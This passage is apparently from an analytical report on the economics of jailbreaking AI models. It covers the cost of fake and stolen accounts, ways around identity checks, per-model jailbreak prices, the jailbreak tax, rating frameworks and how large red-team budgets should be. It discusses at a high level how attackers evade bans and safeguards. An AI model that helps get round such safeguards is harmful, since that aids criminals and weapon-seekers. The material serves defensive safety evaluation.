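whereas an estimate that assigns a separate number to each account gives *K* + *c*. Their example uses prices for fake Google accounts from 2013 and 2014. A single-use code cost 14 cents, a SIM card that could verify at least five accounts cost between 14 and 42 cents, and the other costs of an account came to about half a cent. Someone who buys a code for each account pays 14.6 cents per account. Someone who shares SIM cards pays between 3.4 and 9 cents, so the simple estimate is between 1.6 and 4.3 times too high. With the Cambridge index's newer code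 prices in place of the old ones, the error ranges from 1.2 to 4.3 times.

Some ways of making accounts more expensive hurt honest users more than attackers. In the version with 42-cent SIM cards, a one-cent rise in the price of a code costs an honest newcomer one cent but doesn't affect the attacker, who buys SIM cards instead. By contrast, a limit of three accounts per number raises the attacker's bill for 60 accounts from $5.38 to $8.74 without adding any cost for someone who wants one account. Maleki and colleagues acknowledge that the limit would inconvenience people with good reasons to keep several accounts. Their honest newcomer also has to buy a code, but the paper on leaderboard voting points out that most people already own a phone.

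A developer can limit how many of its own accounts share a phone number, but not how many accounts elsewhere use it. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card from popular services and profit from the rest, so the price of a fake account at an AI developer may cover very little of the card's cost.

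### Campaigns that use thousands of accounts

Fraudsters have already assembled accounts on the scale of the invented case. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says the companies used services that resell access and replace banned accounts, and that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

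The 16 million exchanges average roughly 670 per account. At that rate an attacker would need about 900 accounts for 600,000 queries. But most of the requests Anthropic describes sought help with coding and reasoning, which a filter for weapons questions wouldn't be expected to flag. The average therefore shows how many requests a fake account can make when they look ordinary. Moonshot sent 3.4 million exchanges through what Anthropic calls hundreds of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. A search for a jailbreak would look much more suspicious, and developers don't publish how many flags they tolerate.

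Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, based partly on traffic records that outsiders cannot inspect. It says it detected MiniMax's campaign, which totaled more than 13 million exchanges, while it was still active, and could follow events through to the launch of the model MiniMax was training. An operator may therefore still get what it wants after its campaign is detected.

People without an industrial budget can also get account-pooling tools. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 513 open-source projects that turn free access to chatbots into a service other programs can use; 93 per cent of the projects date from 2026. They traced 1,588 routes through these projects to 64 AI services and found that 19.1 per cent of the routes could choose between several accounts or rotate through them. Of the 62 services whose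 terms they read, 58 explicitly banned at least one of the practices involved. The projects exist to save money rather than to jailbreak models, and Hou and colleagues did not measure how many people use them.

Free accounts reduce both terms of the formula, because queries are free and a banned attacker only has to sign up again. But these accounts have tight usage limits, and developers often reserve their strongest models for paying customers.

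### When somebody else pays

A thief can avoid both fees and sign-ups by using another customer's account. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), from the identity-security company Okta, describes criminals who steal the credentials that keep people and programs logged in. One software architect received a $25,000 bill in April 2026. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. The security firm Unit 42 has handled cases in which thieves connected stolen credentials to a resale service within minutes, and the charges approached $1 million before the victim noticed.

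Stolen access still has a price, since the thief could sell it. Kirk reports that resellers advertise discounts of 70 to 90 per cent. At those rates, the $300 of queries in the invented case would be worth between $30 and $90. The saving is trivial compared with the cost of the accounts, so a stolen credential is useful to a jailbreaker mainly because the flags count against its owner. Business accounts are the most attractive, because a company may take months to notice the extra usage, according to eSentire, and $300 would be easy to miss in a large bill. The developer could still notice the flags. Some providers now log affected customers out and remove their payment cards to limit the damage.

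Most buyers in this market want access that is cheap or otherwise unavailable to them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes the market to the high price of leading models and to developers' refusal to serve some countries. A jailbreaker can hide among these customers and leave the reseller to replace banned accounts, but he has to trust the reseller. Unit 42 warns that resellers may monitor customers' requests and may send them to an inferior model, in which case the attacker may spend weeks jailbreaking the wrong model.

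### What identity checks change

Identity checks raise the price of an account and can limit how many a person can open. According to Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？*, OpenAI began in April 2025 to require a government ID from organisations that wanted API access to its advanced models. OpenAI accepts only physical IDs, and each can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check for some users, who must show a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic introduced the check in July 2026, about three weeks after some ordinary ChatGPT users reported being asked for the same things.

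OpenAI's 90-day rule works like the limit on accounts per phone number, but passports are much harder to buy than SIM cards. Twenty people with genuine documents could verify twenty organisations in 90 days. Under the invented terms, those accounts would last for a combined 400 flags, enough for 800 queries. An attack needing 600,000 queries would be impossible without other people's documents.

Attackers can also buy verified accounts. In November 2026 Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* reported that intermediaries in Russia charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get an account through Anthropic's identity check, or about $50 to $62 assuming 80 roubles to the dollar. They pay citizens of Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, many of them building workers, to verify accounts in their own names. Life.ru is a tabloid and took the story from a Telegram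 channel, so the price is a rough indication at best. At that price, the 15,000 accounts would cost between $750,000 and $930,000, close to the $1 million limit for a criminal group, though an intermediary who recruits on building sites probably could not supply that many people at that price. The skilled searcher who needs 85 accounts would pay about $4,250 to $5,300, which a lone professional could afford.

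Identity checks do little against an attacker with a clean record and his own passport. He passes in a few minutes because the check verifies his identity, not his intentions. Afterwards the developer can give the police his name, which should deter a fraudster but matters less to somebody who expects to die in the attack. Checks also fail when a thief takes over a verified account. They protect only the models that require them, so a group like Boko Haram, which has already used several companies' chatbots, could turn to another developer's.

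These checks take honest users' time, reduce their privacy and sometimes lock them out. Anthropic says verification typically takes under five minutes. At five minutes each, a million honest customers would spend about 83,000 hours on it. Anthropic rejects digital identity documents and temporary paper ones, which excludes some honest people. In October 2026 The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* described a paying customer with a Russian passport who lived in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers its service. He said Anthropic suspended his account immediately after he verified it, two days after charging him for another month. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* reports failed appeals by other Russians in supported countries, although some users passed with Russian driving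 licences. Both articles rely on what users said, and neither outlet could establish why Anthropic had blocked them.

Wrongly flagged requests from honest users also limit how strictly a developer can ban accounts. A security researcher who sends 1,000 legitimate requests a month, of which the filters wrongly flag 1 per cent, would collect ten flags a month. If the developer tolerated only 20 flags in total, she would lose her account after two months. A developer with many such customers has to tolerate more flags, improve its filters, or find another way to recognise legitimate professionals.

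### Vetted access for cyber and biological work

Vetted-access programmes are a way to recognise people who defend computer systems. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced one in February 2026. Its members meet fewer refusals on security work, and since April those who pass the most demanding checks have been able to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained further for that work. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members must provide a government identity document, pass a further identity check of the kind banks use, and share signals such as the condition of their device. Since 1 September 2026 they have also had to log in with a physical security key or return to the ordinary level of access.

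The physical key protects the account from theft. Kirk says Okta has not yet seen passkeys, the kind of credential the key holds, in any of the sign-up fraud that it tracks. But a key cannot stop a member from misusing his own access or logging in for someone else. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, which covers vetted access for businesses and security practitioners, that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

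The programmes can raise an attacker's costs in two ways. A criminal who wants the more permissive model must supply a believable professional history as well as a document, which should cost more than the 5,000 roubles charged for an ordinary verification. Once legitimate researchers have moved to vetted accounts, a developer could also tolerate fewer flags from everybody else. In the invented case, cutting the number tolerated from 20 to 5 would raise the cost of accounts from $15,000 to $60,000. It is not publicly known whether any developer has done this.

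Developers disagree about how many people to admit. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for wide release, to about 40 organisations. Suppose each member has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing their access or having it stolen. The chance of at least one such case is 95 per cent with 3,000 members and about 4 per cent with 40. This comparison understates the smaller programme's risk, because each organisation has many employees who could misuse or lose access. It also ignores the defenders left without a tool that attackers may eventually obtain.

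Neither approach reliably stops a state. A firm that works for an intelligence service can have real offices, qualified staff and a real record of security work, and it can apply under its own name. Less sophisticated fraudsters have already used special programmes. Anthropic says fraudsters most often set up accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification for all three.

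Developers have published much less about vetted access for biological work. The checks should be easier in some respects, because most legitimate researchers in sensitive areas of biology belong to a university, company or public laboratory that the developer can contact, whereas many good security researchers work alone. A lone extremist would struggle to fake such an affiliation, but a graduate student with bad intentions would already have one, as would scientists in a state weapons programme, who may work at institutes that also do ordinary medical research.

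## What is a jailbreak worth to the attacker?

The cost of an attempt, *C*, includes fees, labour and replacement accounts. Whether an attacker accepts that cost depends on *V*, what a working jailbreak is worth to him, and on *A*, what he could gain by doing something else.

### What criminals stand to gain

A criminal earns money from the fraud or break-in that a jailbroken model helps with, so the jailbreak is worth whatever it saves him in costs plus any extra proceeds. A cyberattack has several stages, and a model may make one far cheaper while leaving another as expensive as before. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating AI's cyberattack abilities therefore breaks attacks into stages to identify those where AI could cut the attacker's costs most.

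Suppose a gang that breaks into companies for ransom adds up the cost of each stage of a campaign. It can work without a model, use a cheap and weakly protected one, or jailbreak a leading one. The figures in this example are all invented.

| Stage | No model | Weaker model | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | $6,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Preparing tools | $12,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
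| Getting in | $20,000 | $16,000 | $6,000 |
| Collecting and laundering the money | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | $48,000 | $32,500 | $20,000 |

The leading model saves the gang $28,000 a campaign compared with working unaided, and the weaker model saves $15,500, so jailbreaking the leading model adds $12,500 a campaign. That jailbreak might cost $20,000, enough to buy 100 hours of a scarce specialist's time, while the weaker model might cost a few hundred dollars to break. At those prices, the gang should choose the leading model only if it expects to run at least two campaigns before the developer blocks the jailbreak.

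One stage, getting in, accounts for $10,000 of the $12,500. A filter that reliably blocked help with that stage alone would remove most of the reason to attack the leading model. Laundering makes up half the cost of the cheapest campaign, and no jailbreak in this example reduces it.

A better model may also increase the gang's revenue. If a successful campaign brings in $100,000 and the leading model raises the chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent, the model is worth another $10,000 per campaign, and the gang would jailbreak it even to run a single campaign.

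There is little evidence of how much attackers earn. The seller who used Claude to write ransomware charged $400 to $1,200 a package, so he would have needed between 17 and 50 sales to recover $20,000. Criminals who rented compliant models for about $65 a month presumably expected to make at least that much from them. We can infer little from the rent about how much more they would have paid, because a seller who competes with free open-weight models cannot charge much more than it costs to run one.

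Someone who finds a jailbreak can also sell it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's argument that, without legitimate and well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell on a black market. The seller in *Malla* took in about $14,000 a month, so he could not have matched a $35,000 bounty for a jailbreak that lasted a month, but an intelligence service could. Black-market buyers don't always have to compete with a bounty. Anthropic's reporting programme for hacking jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 pays nothing, though it lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company.

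Some criminals have little use for a jailbreak. A scammer who wants polite, grammatical letters, for example, may get them by asking. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic lists fraud and scams that involve no malware as outside the scope of its hacking filters. Other filters block some of the activities on that list, and Anthropic doesn't consider some of the rest harmful.

### When the aim is mass harm

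For an attacker who wants to kill a large number of people, the value of a jailbreak is better judged by comparing it with the effort the rest of the project takes than by putting a price on it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, some former Boko Haram members said they were unequivocally willing to use chemical or biological weapons, and no sales figure would measure what those weapons were worth to them.

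The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo began working on the nerve agent sarin in 1993 and released it on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. If five people had worked full time on such a project for two years, they would have spent about 20,000 hours. A ten-hour jailbreak would add 0.05 per cent to that, and a 100-hour jailbreak would add 0.5 per cent. If the group's chance of success grows in proportion to its effort, a 100-hour jailbreak is worthwhile if it raises that chance from 5 per cent to more than 5.025 per cent.

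Some people conclude from calculations like these that jailbreaking will only ever be a minor nuisance to a serious weapons programme. UK AISI's timings support this view, since its experts took about seven hours to jailbreak the later of the two systems they compared. The search alone would have to take 2,000 hours to make up a tenth of the project's labour. Anthropic's bounty hunters collectively spent roughly that long for each universal jailbreak they found against one design of its filters, but the person who found it spent only 100 hours.

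The conclusion is less certain for biology than for other subjects. Timm and colleagues broke two of their four models cheaply in chemistry but none in biology. Getting chemical-weapons instructions out of a model in an afternoon is therefore weak evidence of how long it would take to get biological ones.

A weapon-maker doesn't need a universal jailbreak, though. He may care about one agent and a few dozen questions, and if his group has a skilled jailbreaker, it could look for a separate jailbreak for each question. That ought to be easier than finding one that works on everything. FAR.AI's search could not have measured how much easier, because it dropped any candidate that failed on more than half of the eight opening requests in a domain, including any that worked perfectly on two and never on the other six.

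In the closest measurement on recent filters, one bounty hunter needed 30 hours to jailbreak Anthropic's final design, but that jailbreak was still fairly broad. A single-topic jailbreak could take less time, but it might also take much more than ten hours if the developer has concentrated its filters on that topic, as developers have reason to do for the most dangerous biology.

Repeated searching raises the risk of detection, which a count of hours leaves out. A group that needs a new jailbreak for each of forty questions gives the developer forty chances to notice its flagged requests. A flag could lead to an investigation that ends the group's whole project, whereas a fraudster loses at most a cheap account.

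Checking the answers slows a novice down further. If six attempts produce six plausible but conflicting procedures, a trained chemist or biologist may recognise the correct one, but a novice would have to test them in turn, which would be slow and might be fatal. Safeguards that prevent quick, repeated questioning hinder novices more than experts.

The ten-hour argument is therefore probably right for a state programme, which has specialists in both the weapon and the model, and perhaps for a well-organised group that can hire or train them. It is weakest for a lone amateur, who lacks the jailbreaking skill that the ten-hour figure depends on.

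### The next best option

When a model refuses, an attacker can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race over whether the attacker first gives up or settles for something less serious, attracts enough attention for security staff to catch him, or finds a model weak enough to break. FAR.AI concludes that everyone's security depends heavily on the least secure leading models an attacker can reach.

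In every domain except biology, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest of the four models to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the next cheapest, according to FAR.AI's July 2026 prices for an attacker who screens candidates.

An attacker who wants help with explosives, and would be satisfied with what Grok 4.5 can tell him, pays $164 to jailbreak it. If Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 ten times harder to break, he would still pay $164. If xAI fixed Grok, he would pay $316 to jailbreak Gemini. Improvements to Claude or GPT would affect what he pays only if xAI and Google both fixed their models, because he would then have to jailbreak Claude or GPT.

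Claude's safeguards matter to an attacker who needs help that Grok cannot give. They mainly protect Claude's advantage in ability over the best model that is easy to break. That advantage may be small for a task that many models do well, such as explaining a well-documented technique, and large for finding a software flaw that no other model can find. In July 2026, the developers of the weaker pair had more room than Anthropic or OpenAI to make it harder for attackers to get answers to ordinary questions about explosives or hacking.

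Biology is the exception. The test found no cheap route there, and any one of the four developers would have created one by relaxing its biology filters, so all four had reason to keep them.

Attackers can't easily get around the newer models by switching to older ones from the strongest developers. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the stronger Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, days after FAR.AI launched the leaderboard, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned that someone had found a universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks, though they don't say what it cost.

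Attackers can also fall back on open-weight models. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's tracker found them generally easier to manipulate than closed models, although much of that result concerns outsiders who plant instructions in material the model reads. An attacker who can wait for open-weight models to catch up can have today's leading ability without jailbreaking a closed model. UK AISI put that lag at four to seven months for hacking.

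The time open-weight models take to catch up limits what a jailbreak of the leading model is worth to a criminal. The gang in the invented case gains $12,500 a campaign by using the leading model instead of the weaker one. If it runs one campaign a month and open-weight models close the gap in four to seven months, the jailbreak is worth between $50,000 and $87,500, provided it keeps working. If the developer blocks it every month, the gang must pay $20,000 for each replacement and loses $7,500 a month.

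Ordinary search is free and carries no risk of a ban, but the attacker has to find scattered pieces, fit them together and notice the errors. A jailbreak is worth only what the model adds beyond search, which many tests don't measure. FAR.AI's reviewers counted an answer as a jailbreak if it was specific enough for an expert to check. They did not assess whether it was accurate or how much it added to what a reader could find elsewhere.

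The outside experts who reviewed FAR.AI's harmful requests also disagreed more about chemistry and explosives than about the other subjects. Requests in those two subjects can more easily have an innocent purpose if they don't state a harmful one. Attackers who pay the low prices there may therefore get some answers they could have found in a textbook, though Timm and colleagues tried to limit this problem when they built the test.

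An attacker with money can hire an expert instead of jailbreaking a model. At the $60 to $200 an hour used earlier, 100 hours of expert help costs $6,000 to $20,000, and the expert can judge an answer as well as give one. This may be a good alternative for ordinary crime, since criminals already hire each other for their skills. An attacker who wants a weapon, though, has to reveal his plan to somebody who may go to the police. A jailbroken model is worth more to him than the expert's hourly rate suggests, because he doesn't have to trust anyone with the plan.

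### Does a jailbroken model lose ability?

Every comparison so far assumes that a jailbroken model is as capable as the same model without safeguards. Researchers began to question this when they noticed that jailbroken models could comply but answer poorly. In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues introduced the term *jailbreak tax* for the percentage of its normal performance that a model loses when jailbroken.

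Harmful answers are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke them. They tried eight attacks, mainly on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models, and also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku. The drop in accuracy, which they call the jailbreak tax, ranged from almost nothing to more than 90 per cent, depending on the attack. An attacker who chose the wrong jailbreak could therefore get past the safeguards and end up with a nearly useless model.

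That result offered developers some reassurance, since stronger filters might force attackers into elaborate jailbreaks that make the answers worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, tested whether the result still held. The researchers ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bounty programme or professional red teams, and the rest from published research.

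The models answered multiple-choice questions from five sets, four about biology and laboratory work and one covering graduate-level science. Zhu and colleagues worded each question ten ways and kept the best score for each jailbreak, to imitate an attacker who works at getting good answers. They retested Opus 4.6 with its longest reasoning setting because it had scored well below its published results without that setting.

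Under a jailbreak, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its performance, or 20.4 points on the tests, and Opus 4.6 at its longest setting lost 7.7 per cent, or 7.1 points. Dividing the points lost by the percentage lost gives a rough estimate of the underlying scores. The last two rows of the table show how often a model with those scores would answer ten separate questions in a row correctly.

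| | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without a jailbreak | About 62% | About 92% |
| Average score with a jailbreak | About 41% | About 85% |
| Ten right in a row, no jailbreak | 0.8% | 43% |
| Ten right in a row, jailbroken | 0.01% | 20% |

The jailbroken Opus 4.6 remained far better than the untouched Haiku. Zhu and colleagues found that it also beat the untouched Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model, on all five sets of questions, and came within a few points of the untouched Opus 4.5 on four of them. An attacker who can jailbreak the strongest model therefore does better with it than with a weaker model that answers freely. With older models, the weaker model could be the better choice, since one jailbreak left Claude Opus 4 scoring not far above chance, which many weaker models could beat.

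The last two rows assume that every step must be right and that errors are independent, which is harsh because people correct mistakes as they go. They show why a small loss on single questions could become a large one on a long project. Zhu and colleagues found heavier losses in a preliminary test where the model had to work through many steps by itself. A version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse harmful requests lost 40 per cent on average in that test. Across all the models, the loss was also bigger on the questions that needed the most reasoning (21.8 per cent) than on those that mainly tested knowledge (12.0 per cent), but that pattern is suggestive at best because there were only five sets of questions.

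An attacker cannot simply pick the jailbreak that reduces the model's ability least, because most of the 28 no longer get past Anthropic's filters. Zhu and colleagues tested how often each jailbreak got 25 harmful biology requests past the filters on the three protected models. Some elaborate ones succeeded on between 52 and 92 per cent of the requests but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The runner-up overall succeeded on 84 per cent of requests on two of the models and reduced ability by 10 to 14 per cent.

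UK AISI's automated attack, which took specialists to build, did better than all of these attacks. It got 92 to 100 per cent of the requests past the filters and reduced the model's ability by less than 5 per cent. The jailbreak tax therefore seems to fall mainly on attackers without specialist skill, who must use whatever jailbreaks they can find.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer's argument that a model is safe to release should not rely on jailbreaks making the model less capable. That seems right, even though their evidence has gaps. They tested only Claude models, on harmless questions that stood in for harmful ones. Choosing the best of ten wordings also requires an answer key, which an attacker lacks, so he would probably do somewhat worse. But a developer cannot safely assume that the attacker will choose a bad wording, and the loss of ability from jailbreaks has been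 shrinking as models improve.

### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published the first version of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It resembles CVSS, the standard scale security teams use to rate software flaws. Kumari's *Explained* lists the framework's four factors, and *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, describes what the lowest and highest scores mean.

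| Factor | A score of zero | A score of three |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools can do | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model throughout | A novice can start it with little effort, and the attack then runs automatically |
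| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending on queries, privileged access or specialised computing | Anyone can look it up |

The first two factors measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The framework adds the severity and likelihood scores into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Without these limits, addition would rank some less dangerous jailbreaks above more dangerous ones. A public, easy and versatile jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3, or 9. A more dangerous one that turned the model into an expert attacker, but was narrow and took effort to find and use, might score only 3 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 6.

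Capability gain limits the other factors because they only describe how widely and easily an attacker can use what the jailbreak provides. A jailbreak that provides nothing new changes little, however widely it spreads. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreaker who persuades a model to flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain unless it produces a better attack than theirs. The Forum adds that a jailbreak scoring zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle these cases through their normal policies. In the terms used earlier, capability gain is an attempt to score *V* after subtracting the next best option.

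Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had published a similar draft scale in July. It runs from level 0 to level 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Scoring stops at level 0 if the capability gain is zero. The draft scores the capability gain lower when a jailbreak produces many answers but only some work, since the attacker then has to supply the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. Staff can raise the final level above the calculated one, for example when there is no quick fix, but can never lower it.

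Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

A moving baseline makes sense for one developer deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it works less well as a guide for the industry. Suppose only two rival models can write a dangerous kind of attack, and both have cheap jailbreaks. If each developer counts the rival's jailbroken model as an existing tool, each can rate its own jailbreak at zero and leave it unfixed, although fixing both would take the ability away from attackers. The safest definition of an "existing" tool would exclude anything an attacker can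 reach only by jailbreaking another model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale and want other developers to agree on similar ones, including for weapons. They also complain that developers grade the jailbreaks outsiders report to them, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to play them down. Developers have the most room to do this when they score capability gain, because judging it takes expert opinion about both the model and every alternative, and a low score on it limits the total.

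Neither scale measures the cost of discovery in dollars. Anthropic gives its lowest discoverability score to a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find, or one that a trusted reporter keeps secret. None of the successful searches that UK AISI and Anthropic have timed took anywhere near months, since even 100 hours is only two and a half working weeks. Publishing a secret jailbreak would raise its score even though the jailbreak itself hadn't changed.

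### The attacker's gain and society's loss

An attacker's gain can be a tiny fraction of everyone else's losses. In 2012 Ross Anderson and colleagues estimated that the network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 had earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion blocking spam. Even a third of that spending is over 120 times what the owners earned.

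SaferAI, a French non-profit, models AI-assisted cyberattacks using the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm when it does. These four quantities make the same comparison possible for a jailbreak. Suppose a criminal sells 200 customers access to a jailbroken model for $65 a month each. Each customer attempts five attacks a month, one in ten succeeds, and a successful attack earns the customer $2,000 but costs the victim $20,000 in lost business and repairs. All of these numbers except the $65 price are invented.

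| Per month | Amount |
|---|---|
| Seller's revenue (200 × $65) | $13,000 |
| Customers' takings (100 successful attacks × $2,000) | $200,000 |
| Victims' losses (100 × $20,000) | $2,000,000 |

The seller weighs the cost of a jailbreak against the $13,000, not the $2 million. A safeguard that forced him to spend $15,000 a month on new jailbreaks would put him out of business and prevent losses more than a hundred times as large. For crimes like this, developers can provide a great deal of protection by moderately raising the attacker's costs. The seller's customers might still find another supplier or pay more, since they take in enough to afford a much higher rent.

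This reasoning fails when the attacker wants the harm itself. A jailbreak is worth more to someone who hopes to cause mass death if it leads to a larger loss to society. Raising the price above his likely profit won't deter him, because he doesn't expect to profit. A price he can't afford, a high chance of being caught, or a model that cannot help him can stop him. The size of society's loss also affects how hard a developer should test the model, which the next section covers.

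Losses also depend on what the model can access. Kumari reports Microsoft's advice to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. The same jailbreak that gets a rude paragraph out of a simple chatbot could expose customer records if the model can access and act on a company's files.

A jailbreak can do harm even when no criminal uses it. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, an alleged narrow jailbreak, limited to hacking, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic has since restored the model worldwide. Its hacking filters deliberately block some harmless requests to catch more harmful ones, and Anthropic set that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Those refusals also hinder security staff who use the model to defend their own systems.

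## How should a red team's budget follow from the attacker's?

A red team's failure to find a jailbreak is evidence about real attackers only if the team searched about as hard as they will. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out five steps for developers. First, the developer states what its safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind. Second, it describes the safeguards it will use, including those that keep attackers off the service and those that keep the defences up to date. Third, it uses red-teaming, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks to gather evidence that the safeguards work, and has outsiders collect or check the evidence. Fourth, it schedules retests, because people keep finding jailbreaks after launch. Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the schedule are good enough.

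The principles leave open how much red-teaming would be good enough. In a later post, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, researchers there describe the missing piece as a threshold, meaning how much measured resistance a developer should require for a given level of risk. One way to set a threshold is to work backwards from the attacker:

1. Choose the attacker that the safeguards must stop, and the domain.
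2. Estimate what that attacker can spend in hours, queries and accounts. If attackers share their findings, add their efforts together.
3. Convert the attacker's effort into red-team effort, allowing for advantages that only the testers have and handicaps that only they face.
4. Decide what chance of success to leave the attacker, and calculate how long the red team must search without finding anything to justify that figure.

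This section starts with the case where a tester's hour and an attacker's hour are worth the same, because that makes the calculation in the last step easiest to follow.

### What a fruitless search proves

Suppose every hour of searching has the same small chance, *r*, of turning up a universal jailbreak. The rule of three, which FAR.AI applied to failed candidates, works for hours too, so after *T* fruitless hours we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 3 ÷ *T*. Since *h* hours turn up nothing with a probability of e^(−*rh*), where e is about 2.718, an attacker with *h* hours succeeds with a probability of at most

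1 − e^(−3*h* ÷ *T*)

Anthropic's bounty hunters spent about 1,700 hours on its final filters without finding a universal jailbreak, so the rate of finding one is at most 3 per 1,700 hours. An attacker who spends 10 hours therefore has at most a 1.7 per cent chance of success. But 200 such attackers spend 2,000 hours in total, and the chance that at least one succeeds could be as high as 97 per cent. At the maximum rate, three or four of the 200 would have a jailbreak if nobody shared one, but all 200 would have one if a successful attacker published it.

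To find out how many fruitless hours would limit the attacker's chance to *q*, we can turn the formula round:

*T* = 3*h* ÷ −ln(1 − *q*)

When *q* is 10 per cent, *T* is about 28 times *h*. The table applies this to the attackers described earlier, using the upper end of the working hours that RAND's categories imply.

| Attacker | Hours | Highest chance of success, given 1,700 fruitless hours | Fruitless hours needed to limit it to 10% |
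|---|---|---|---|
| Casual attacker | 10 | 1.7% | 280 |
| Hobbyist | 48 | 8% | 1,400 |
| Criminal working alone | 240 | 34% | 6,800 |
| 200 casual attackers who share | 2,000 | 97% | 57,000 |
| Criminal group | 9,600 | Over 99.9% | 270,000 |
| State agency | 200,000 | Over 99.9% | 5.7 million |

At $60 an hour, the red team would cost about $410,000 for the lone criminal, $3.4 million for the 200 casual attackers and $340 million for the state agency.

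These percentages are upper limits, and the true chances may be far lower. If the real rate were one find per 2,450 hours, the bounty hunters would have had an even chance of finding nothing, and the pool of 200 would have a 56 per cent chance of success. The rate could also be zero. But the limits apply only to universal jailbreaks, and the bounty hunters found one narrower vulnerability. After a single find, the 95 per cent limit on the rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ *T*, so the lone attacker's chance of finding something similar is at most 2.8 per cent. The best estimate of the pool's chance is 69 per cent.

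For an automated attacker, queries are a better measure than hours. The same bounty hunters sent 198,000 queries, and UK AISI's automated attack sent 660,000 to Anthropic's filters. The formula then gives a limit above 99.9 per cent, so the bounty programme provides almost no evidence about an attacker with a tool like that. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent would take about 19 million unsuccessful queries. At the fees UK AISI paid, these would cost roughly $9,400, far less than the wages needed to match a pool of people. This assumes the red team has a tool as good as the attacker's.

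### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the rate is constant, everyone is equally skilled and the safeguards don't change. None of these assumptions is quite true, and the resulting errors can be large.

Attackers may need days of learning before they have any chance of finding some jailbreaks. Suppose nobody can succeed in their first 50 hours with a model, and each hour after that has a 1 in 100 chance of success. If 170 people test the model for 10 hours each, they will find nothing, however weak the safeguards are against longer attempts. If 17 people test it for 100 hours each, the total is still 1,700 hours, but about seven of them will succeed. This worry is realistic, because Anthropic's successful bounty hunters needed between 27 and 100 hours. A developer that wants to know what patient attackers can do has to hire testers who will each work for as long as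 those attackers would.

The rate can also fall over time if people try their best ideas first. A red team can check for this by recording when each success comes, as Talokar and colleagues did. Their automated attacker gained much less from its second five strategies than from its first five. When the rate falls, a few more hours without a success add less evidence than the formula implies. Hours in which testers repeat each other's failed attempts add almost no evidence.

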